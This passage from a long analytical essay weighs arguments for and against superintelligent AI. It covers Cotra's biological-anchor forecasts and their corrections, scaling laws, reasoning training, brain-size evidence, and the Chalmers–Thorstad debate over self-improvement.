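The most popular reply to Yudkowsky came from the researcher Carl Shulman. He pointed out that the computing power used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour has grown by only a few. Computation also improves software indirectly, because researchers with faster machines can run more experiments and some methods are only worth inventing once computers are fast enough to use them. He concluded that forecasts of AI based on its inputs should consider labour and time as well, but give computation "pride of place".

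The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant amount of labour doesn't produce a constant stock of algorithms, since a hundred researchers who work for thirty years leave behind thirty years of discoveries. She also doubted that more computation could make up for worse algorithms, and asked whether anyone could scale up ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' remarks into questions, until it competed with GPT-3. Yudkowsky had made the same point. He calculated that at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, engineers should be able to match any AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much computation, which he found absurd.

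Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm has a range within which extra computation helps, beyond which returns quickly diminish, and that new algorithms work largely by extending this range. If so, computation may drive most of the improvement, even though new algorithms make it possible to use that computation.

How much of the progress in computer chess came from hardware depends on the level of play used as the benchmark. Christiano gave the example of Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. A program from about twenty years later could have won the same tournament with roughly a fiftieth of the computation, while later hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a thousandfold. By this measure, hardware improved far more than software. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software looks much more important,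 because the old programs couldn't have reached that level on any practical computer.

Shulman gives a good reason to forecast AI from trends in computing power. But Cotra's method also requires an estimate of how much computation is enough, and Shulman does little to show that biology can provide one. Computation could be the largest changing input to AI even if the brain were useless for estimating the amount required.

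Kosoy found what may be the best remaining argument for the anchors. If researchers always find a good algorithm soon after they get the computing power to use it, they will match the brain when they have as much computation as biology used, or sooner if the brain's algorithm is not the best available. The biological figure is then an upper limit on the computation needed. Karnofsky also defended the method as a way to set limits, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

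Using biology to set an upper limit is more sensible than treating the brain as a threshold, but someone still has to choose which biological figure to use. The evolution anchor is a fairly safe choice, although it covers only the nervous systems and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in. But it is so high that it barely restricts the date. Alexander found that the evolution anchor probably implied no such AI this century, even when he assumed faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he also assumed slower improvement in hardware and less spending. The lifetime anchor would set a much tighter limit, but that limit has already failed, as the last part of this section explains.

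### What Cotra got wrong

Six years later, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened. He thought much of her model had held up remarkably well. AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, as she had expected, and her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. But he no longer found her median date in the 2050s plausible.

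Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's data put the figure at 3.0. She relied mainly on a study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a broader goal that researchers couldn't aim at directly. Even the rate in the study, about 1.7 times a year, would have been too low. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

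Growth in *effective compute* is the growth in computing power multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. Alexander reports that effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year, whereas Cotra and a successor model had implied 3.6. (He also gives 3.6 as the actual yearly growth in raw computing power alone.) Over five years, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 600 at the slower rate and about 140,000 at the faster one. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly what Alexander has in mind, would take about twenty-two years at the slower rate and twelve at the faster one.

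In 2023 Tom Davidson built a successor model that included the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data, and with his corrected figures the model gave about 2030.

Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasters, since correcting two numbers would have produced a date close to what many people expected in 2026. But that agreement doesn't yet show that the forecast was right, because 2030 hasn't arrived and Alexander wrote that general AI hadn't been invented. He also admits that Cotra may have been lucky in her choice of anchors, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. Removing all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changed the result.

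The corrections also came from measurements of the AI industry and had nothing to do with brains. They show how fast effective compute was growing, but they don't show that Cotra had correctly estimated how much of it would be needed. Faster growth makes the predicted date less sensitive to errors in her biology-based estimate. If the true requirement is ten thousand times higher than she thought, growth of 10.7 times a year makes up the difference in about four years. For the same reason, human-level AI in 2030 would be only weak evidence that the biological anchors were right.

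### A lifetime of computation

Of all the anchors, the human lifetime is the easiest to compare with existing AI systems. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to become fully productive, then a lifetime of learning takes

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. These are about 20 and 500 times the lifetime figure. Neither system could do everything that a capable adult of 32 can do. So if this estimate of the brain's computing power is right, a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough to produce human-level general intelligence with the methods used for those systems.

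Cotra had expected this. She noted that AI systems already learned from much more experience than any person gets. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which she estimated at about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful assumptions about faces, objects and language that evolution took a very long time to produce. She argued that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough to match human intelligence, some rich company would probably have done it already.

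For these reasons Cotra raised the median for this anchor to 10²⁷ FLOP, and then to 10²⁸ after ruling out amounts that companies had already tried. Grok 4's training used less computation than either figure, but her figures are for 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, matching Grok 4's 2025 training with 2020 algorithms would take about 240 times as much computation, or 10²⁹ FLOP. That exceeds her adjusted median, and nothing like the Industrial Revolution has followed so far. Her low weight of 5% for this anchor therefore looks about right.

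The comparison depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime of brain computation totals 10²² FLOP, which GPT-3's training exceeded in 2020. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4's training exceeded. But if the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, as the most detailed models of neurons suggest, the total is 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times what Grok 4's training used.

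Passing the mark is also weak evidence of whether a machine with the brain's *running* speed would match its intelligence, because a small network can be trained with a lot of compute. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3. When GPT-3 processes text at human reading speed, it performs roughly 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. It was more like a small brain with a hundred lifetimes of reading than a human brain with a third of a lifetime, so its failures are not evidence that a brain-sized network would fail.

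Its successors' abilities are also hard to compare with what a person learns in a lifetime. GPT-4 could discuss law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, more than anyone learns by the age of 32, yet it made mistakes in simple puzzles that a bright child would avoid. The extra computation had greatly improved the models, but it had given them a different mixture of abilities from the one people acquire.

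A more direct test of premise 3 would be to train a network that runs at the brain's speed and give it enough to learn from. On Cotra's short-horizon estimate, which allows for a network that needs ten times the brain's computing power, training would take about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 20,000 times the computation used for Grok 4. With algorithms 240 times as efficient, it would still take about 80 times the computation used for Grok 4.

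## Whether greater speed and larger networks bring greater intelligence

Premise 4 is that a machine with more capacity than the brain will far exceed human intelligence. Extra capacity can make a machine faster or its network larger. A faster machine does the same thinking in less time, while a larger network may think differently, so different kinds of evidence apply to each.

### Faster thinking

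AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a comparison of neurons with electronic parts from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Axons carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while processors can exchange them at the speed of light. Bostrom estimated that anything a person does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence.

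A machine whose parts are ten million times faster than neurons doesn't automatically think ten million times faster than a person. On Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, a computer that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and imitated a brain perfectly would think at ordinary human speed, because its processors would have to do the work of billions of neurons. Fast parts make it possible to think a thousand times faster, but the computer would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and memory to match, which someone would have to pay for.

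Bostrom distinguishes faster thinking from better thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, describes a *speed superintelligence* as one that does what a person can do, only much faster. A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction two decades earlier in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any ..." At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours. It would presumably learn more of what dogs can learn, such as how to tell smells apart, but would not gain human abilities such as algebra.

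Speed doesn't help a mind that can't take the necessary step at all, such as a dog's, but it would help a human mind. People can write down what they have worked out and build on it, so a mathematician who thought a million times faster would do thirty years of work in about sixteen minutes. Vinge thought that a prisoner whose guards thought a million times more slowly would surely find a way to escape.

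Nobody knows whether human minds have gaps like the dog's. A person with a pencil can follow any program, given enough time, but this is only a weak reason to think they don't. Someone who carried out a superintelligent program by hand would be like Searle in his Chinese room, producing excellent answers without understanding them. The answers would be excellent because of the program, and making the person faster wouldn't provide that program.

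Fast thinkers must also wait for physical processes that they can't speed up. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose a biologist spends 90% of a project thinking and 10% waiting for cells to grow. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. To a mind a million times faster than ours, a two-week cell culture would seem to take 38,000 years. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief, which he considers mistaken, that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back.

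Even so, a mind that had the abilities of a good engineer, lawyer and doctor and did a year's work in a day would outperform any person at most intellectual tasks. Speed alone could therefore make premise 4 true in a limited way, if somebody had already built a machine with human-level intelligence.

### Bigger brains

The brain of an African elephant is about three times as large as a human's. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that it also has about three times as many neurons, 257 billion. If the total number of neurons determined intelligence, elephants would be much cleverer than we are. But 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, possibly because elephants have unusual sensory and motor needs.

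The ranking is different for the cortex. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, an elephant's cortex has twice the volume of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the human average as 16 billion, out of 86 billion in the whole brain, though averages for the cortex range from about 10 to 21 billion across studies.

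Crows and their relatives are remarkably capable despite their small brains. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds roughly to our cortex. A raven's whole brain weighs about 14 grams, roughly one three-hundredth the weight of an elephant's. Size is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons a brain has or where they are.

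Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains why a larger brain isn't always more intelligent. In most mammals, neurons grow as the brain grows, so signals have to travel further between them. A cow's brain is over a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter. Primate neurons mostly stay small, whereas a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth found that only the number of neurons in the cortex, together with how fast signals travel between them, correlates closely with intelligence across species.

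This is weak evidence about what causes intelligence, though it seems to support premise 4 because machines can have more units and faster signals. Biologists tried brain weight, then brain weight relative to body weight, then counts of neurons, and preferred measures that put humans near the top. Even the neuron count for the cortex has an exception. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human average. Species also differ in their bodies, senses and social lives, and nobody can enlarge an animal's brain while leaving the rest of the animal unchanged.

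Bostrom relied on a closer comparison, between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three and a half times as large, and he argued that if such minor changes in volume and wiring had such large effects on intelligence, the much greater changes possible in machines would probably have even larger effects. However, volume and wiring changed together, along with language and culture, so we can't tell from this comparison what extra volume alone would have done.

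Differences among people are easier to interpret because people share the same basic design. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found that those with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Most reasonable ways of analysing the data gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 British adults. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* notes that studies with better tests tend to find higher correlations, up to 0.39.

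A correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and IQ scores means that differences in volume statistically account for about 8% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about four IQ points above average. Men have larger brains than women on average, but their average intelligence differs little or not at all, so other features of the brain apparently compensate for size.

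Some of the correlation between brain size and intelligence test scores could come from a shared cause, such as childhood nutrition. To test this, James Lee and colleagues compared siblings in 2019, since siblings usually grow up in the same home. The sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, though the correlation was only about 0.18 after correction for measurement error. This makes it more likely that size has a real but small effect, but other differences between siblings could still explain the result. The human data also cover only the narrow range of brain sizes found in healthy people, so they provide almost no evidence about what a tenfold increase would do.

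### Bigger networks

Engineers can do the experiment that biologists can't. They can build the same kind of artificial network in many sizes, train each one and fit a scaling law to the results. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the following law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token of a text, where the error on each token is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learned from. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the error that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited text, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next.

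Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, which makes it possible to compare Chinchilla with larger models:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted error |
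|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.891 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.752 |

A network ten times larger than the language model Chinchilla, trained on the same text, would predict text only slightly better. However large the network, its loss (a measure of prediction error) could not fall below about 1.85 with that text. Adding parameters therefore soon brings little improvement unless the training data also grow.

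Under the Chinchilla scaling formula for language models, making both the network and its training data ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation and cuts the part of the error above 1.69, the formula's floor, by about half. Each further halving takes another hundredfold increase in computation. The floor is uncertain, since researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to the same experiments in 2024 and got 1.82.

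Lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean greater intelligence. L is an average over all tokens, and many of those tokens test only spelling, grammar or common phrases. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard physics problem, and a better model raises its probability for the right answer from 1% to 90%. Its average error falls by only 0.0045. Another model could get the same improvement by memorising football results, without learning any physics.

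Training a model on human writing doesn't, in principle, limit it to human ability. Yudkowsky has argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a person can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product, followed by the primes. To predict the primes after seeing only the product, a model has to factor it, which may be far beyond the writer's ability. However, a falling prediction error doesn't show that a model has exceeded human ability. Very little writing records thought beyond the human level, and a perfect predictor of students' exam papers would predict their mistakes as well as their correct answers.

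### More training and longer reasoning

Much of the progress in 2025 came from training models to reason at length before answering. After a model had learned to predict text, its developers gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, and strengthened the reasoning that led to correct answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward.

Training a model to reason could raise its scores much more than making it larger. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, solved about 37% of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 9% for the earlier GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, solved 87%. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a network's score on the same contest from about 16% to 71% without making the network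 larger.

It is less clear how much new ability this training creates. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after it, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. In these experiments, training seemed mostly to make models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. That is valuable, but it isn't obviously a way to get far beyond human intelligence. The study doesn't show that longer or different training would have the same limit.

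Longer reasoning has diminishing returns too. On the charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, accuracy rose by roughly equal amounts each time the computation was multiplied by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated from these charts in 2025 that reinforcement learning had to be scaled up by about twice as many powers of ten as reasoning to produce the same improvement. For example, a gain from 100 times more reasoning would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found in 2025 that some models even did worse on certain tasks the longer they reasoned, such as simple counting questions with distracting details.

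Whether small gains are disappointing depends on the task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues pointed out that small improvements in accuracy on single steps can allow a model to complete much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. With 99% accuracy it can manage about 69 steps, and with 99.9% about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which makes the calculation less exact but doesn't change the point.

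By 2026 the leading systems were much more capable than the ones in these studies. But companies had increased size, training and reasoning time while also improving their methods, so the total gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

### From human level to beyond

Chalmers argues that engineers who can build a machine as intelligent as a person will soon be able to build a better one. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His argument runs:

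1. If people create human-level AI, they will do so by an *extendible method*, meaning a method they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.
4. So unless something prevents it, AI+ will follow soon after human-level AI.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on the first. Having children is a method of creating human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because, as Chalmers notes, better sex doesn't make the baby more likely to be a genius. Whole brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either. But he expects machine learning to be extendible, because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

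The more closely engineers copy the brain, the more strongly the analogy supports predicting human-level intelligence, but the less reason it gives to expect anything higher. Engineers might run the copy faster, or experiment with it in ways that nobody could try on a living person. Bostrom suggests adding neurons to one area of the cortex to see what happens. These experiments would be a separate research programme from copying the brain, and they could fail.

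The record of machine learning supports Chalmers's first step, at least for some abilities. Developers have repeatedly improved their systems by extending the same general method, and the scaling law predicts part of the improvement. But they can reliably improve only the ability to predict text or solve problems that a computer can check. This leaves room to doubt that the same method would produce wiser political decisions, where it takes decades to find out who was right.

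Machines may have a limit to their intelligence, but there is no good reason to expect it to coincide with ours. Kelly suggests that human intelligence is already near the maximum when he asks what evidence we have that "the limit is not us". Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution has happened to reach the limit so recently, and the physical evidence supports him. Scientific American describes human intelligence as constrained by the energy neurons use, the space that wiring takes up and the noise in very thin axons. An axon twice as wide uses twice the energy but carries signals only about 40% faster. None of these is a general limit on thought, and a data centre can be larger than a skull and use more than 20 watts.

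A machine slightly more intelligent than humans still wouldn't satisfy premise 4. Chalmers counts a machine as superintelligent, or "AI++", only if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument for superintelligence relies on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

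The outcome depends heavily on whether this thesis is true. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even an infinite series of generations will end up only about 21% above the starting point.

Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, can't show that returns will stay high over many generations. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, and notes that many people may have been more intelligent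 than Turing without being able to design a computer. These seem like good objections. The example makes a large jump believable at one moment, but premise 4 requires the returns to stay high for much longer.

### Exponential hardware, linear gains

Thorstad thinks the record of computing is evidence against this. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance rose only about linearly, so each equal improvement required multiplying the computing power again.

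He makes the same point with transistors. The best circuits had 3,500 of them in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would believe. Kurzweil partly agrees. He wrote to Kelly that AI advances by adding levels one at a time, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms.

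But intelligence has no agreed unit, and whether a gain counts as "linear" depends on the unit. Chess is the clearest case. A player who is d Elo points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. This means odds of 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year is therefore improving linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Neither description is wrong.

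The transistor figures have the same ambiguity. A 33-million-fold increase is about 25 doublings. If every doubling adds one unit of intelligence, computers have gained 25 units, which sounds much less absurd than a 33-million-fold gain. Chalmers had already noticed that changing the scale could turn an argument for explosive growth into an argument against it. He answered that a useful measure must agree reasonably well with our ordinary judgements of intelligence. But those judgements are too vague to tell us whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another.

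Thorstad asks his opponents for a plausible measure that has grown exponentially, and says that nobody has produced one. A year later the research organisation METR offered a candidate. It measured tasks by the time they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, as Alexander reported, task length grew roughly as the square root of effective compute. On this measure, Thorstad is right that performance grows more slowly than its inputs, but wrong that it grows at best linearly over time. METR's tasks came mostly from software and related work, so the measure is hardly a general unit of intelligence.

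The transistor argument also leaves out software. For most of those fifty years, people used the extra transistors to run spreadsheets, games and web browsers faster.

Linear progress can still carry machines far beyond humans. Thorstad's survey includes chess, where programs passed the world champion long ago. Programs and people are rated in separate competitions, but the best programs are probably about 700 rating points ahead of the best people. With that gap, a world champion could expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. If progress in other fields were equally steady, machines would eventually far surpass us there too, as long as people could keep multiplying the inputs.

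Thorstad's best point is that computers may not be able to keep improving rapidly. Research gets harder as people make the easier discoveries. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research. Trends that look explosive can also flatten. In a model published in 1960, the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if its growth trend continued. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

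These considerations count heavily against the claim Thorstad disputes, that machines which improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. They count less against premise 4, which sets no deadline. If each step beyond human ability takes ten times the resources of the last, progress depends on how many steps people can take before they run out of money, energy or data, and we can't work that out from the brain.

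A commenter on *Summary*, a condensed version of Thorstad's paper, agrees that "intelligence" is too vague to support a rigorous argument and suggests asking about research output instead. Even if each improvement is harder than the last, progress can accelerate if AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty. AI systems might then do vastly more intellectual work than people can, even if no single machine is vastly more intelligent than a person.

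### One scale or many

Kelly objects to ranking intelligence on a single scale. He thinks intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, so he considers "smarter than humans" meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He expects machines to surpass us in many ways, but predicts that no single machine will surpass us at everything, just as no machine beats an average person at every physical task.

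Kelly is right that animals don't form a ladder, and this weakens arguments that place a mouse, a chimpanzee, a person and a superintelligent machine along one line. But a machine can be superior in every domain without a common scale for comparing domains, because each domain has its own standards. A system could be compared with the best people at chess by games won, at medical diagnosis by patients' outcomes, and at engineering by the strength and cost of its bridges. If it beat them by a wide margin in virtually all domains, it would be superintelligent on Bostrom's definition.

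The definition already applies domain by domain. Bostrom uses it to explain why the scientific community isn't a superintelligence. The community can do many things that no individual can, but it is worse than a person in many fields, and you can't have a real-time conversation with it. Kelly's squirrel isn't superintelligent either, because it too is worse than a person in many fields.

Kelly also argues that a general-purpose mind has to make compromises and so can't match specialised ones. This is often true in engineering, but a superintelligent machine only has to beat people, whose minds also involve compromises, not every specialised machine. A phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera and is a worse calculator than a supercomputer, but almost nobody can draw or multiply as accurately. A large computer could also contain many specialised programs and choose between them.

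Chalmers restates his argument so that it doesn't depend on a single measure of intelligence. This version requires an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability, and enough connection between it and other abilities we care about. If better programmers can build systems that are better at science, scientific ability may rise along with programming ability. Chalmers admits that the strength of these connections is an open question. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but that pattern may not hold for machines.

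Kelly's objection has more force against the link between capacity and intelligence than against the definition of superintelligence. Premise 4 assumes that extra capacity raises intelligence as a whole, but the results from 2025 show that it needn't. GPT-4.5 was larger than o3-mini and much worse at contest mathematics. More capacity might make a machine superhuman at tasks its developers can score easily, while its judgement on other matters improves slowly or not at all.

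*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority in only one or two respects might still give an AI a decisive advantage over people. That may be true, but a machine could have that much power without coming close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

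## Whether predicting superintelligence needs the brain at all

Superintelligent machines might still arrive even if critics of the brain-computer analogy are right that nobody can say how many FLOP/s would match the brain, that no computer can copy its methods, and that a machine of equal capacity wouldn't be equally intelligent. These criticisms would defeat one argument for the prediction without showing that the prediction is false. People who make this reply usually point to aircraft, which don't flap their wings but fly faster and carry more than any bird. Many forecasters no longer estimate the brain's capacity and instead work from the record of AI systems themselves.

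### Aircraft and birds

For centuries, people who wanted to fly built machines with flapping wings. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley proposed using a fixed wing for lift and something else for thrust, and nearly every aeroplane since has used this design.

The same physics governs birds and aeroplanes. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wing and C depends on its shape and angle. A flyer ten times as long as another, with the same proportions, weighs a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the wing area. To stay up it must fly about 3.2 times as fast. Muscles can't supply the power for this beyond a certain size, and the heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms. Engines can supply it, and a Boeing 747 can take off at about 400 tonnes.

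A machine can surpass an organism without resembling it when people can judge the result without referring to the organism, as they can with speed and load, and when the organism's limits come from its materials or its evolution rather than from the task itself. Both conditions seem to hold for many intellectual tasks. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who finds it, and the skull limits the size of a brain but doesn't constrain a data centre. This is a good answer to the objection that a machine can't be intelligent because it doesn't work like a brain.

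The case for expecting superintelligence is much weaker than the case for expecting powered flight was. Aeronautical engineers have the lift equation, and the Wright brothers could test wing shapes in a wind tunnel before flying. AI developers have scaling laws that predict a network's error on text, but no equation that predicts how intelligent the network will be.

Aircraft also beat birds at only a few of the things birds do. No aircraft can perch on a twig, feed itself, heal a torn wing and raise young. In 2022 a bar-tailed godwit a few months old flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping to eat. More than a century of aviation hasn't produced a "superbird" that greatly exceeds birds in virtually everything they do, as Bostrom's superintelligence must exceed people. Hardly anyone would pay for a superbird, whereas AI companies want a machine that can do every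 kind of intellectual work. Still, the comparison fits superintelligence no better than it fits a future of machines that far outdo us only at selected tasks.

People also chose the aircraft example knowing that powered flight had succeeded. Roboticists have spent decades trying to match the human hand, and nobody cites their record as a reason for confidence. As a forecast, the aircraft comparison is another argument from analogy, and it gives neither a date nor a probability.

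### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves used birds to support the opposite conclusion in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a reply to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the modeller must also know how the parts work together. They thought the same was true of the brain.

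AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045, Kurzweil's date, because they have only begun to understand it and would have to speed up enormously. Allen and Greaves expected them to slow down instead, because scientists need ever more specialised knowledge as they learn more about a natural system. They called this effect the "complexity brake". According to Innovation Toronto, Allen told *Forbes* that engineering a brain was like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

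Allen and Greaves had little hope for the other two routes either. Cannon (2011) replied on duplication in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He argued, much as Sandberg and Bostrom had, that people could copy a brain without understanding it, and he expected rapidly improving scanners to supply the detail. Attempts to build a convincing digital worm have so far failed, which favours Allen's view.

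As for building intelligence from scratch, Allen thought existing AI was "narrow, rigid, and brittle". For example, he said a program couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. Commenters discuss this example in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*. One complained that Allen was too focused on copying human intelligence, and noted that the economist Robin Hanson had also criticized his reasoning.

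The commenter was right. AlexNet won its contest the following year, and engineers have since built systems that easily make inferences like the tightrope one, although neuroscientists are still far from the understanding Allen had in mind. The engineers wrote a learning rule and supplied examples and computing power. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that in October 2026 four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and eventually fight a dragon. Without being given roles or a strategy, they divided up the work, warned one another of dangers and wrote 2,783 small programs in about 27 hours.

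Some knowledge of the brain did help. Artificial neural networks began as a model of nerve cells, and the designers of early image-recognition networks based their layers on what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats. But that neuroscience dated from the 1940s to 1960s and was rough compared with what Allen thought necessary. The Wright brothers took about as much from birds. Wilbur noticed that buzzards kept their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers built a wing that could twist.

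Allen's conclusion could still prove true, since 2045 is a long way off. "Brittle" also remains a fair description of some systems, such as the four Minecraft agents, which died 605 times.

### How far trained networks resemble brains

If networks consistently became brain-like when engineers trained them on the brain's tasks, the analogy would be stronger than its critics suppose. This would suggest that there are only a few ways to do these tasks, and that knowledge of the brain will apply to any machine that can do them.

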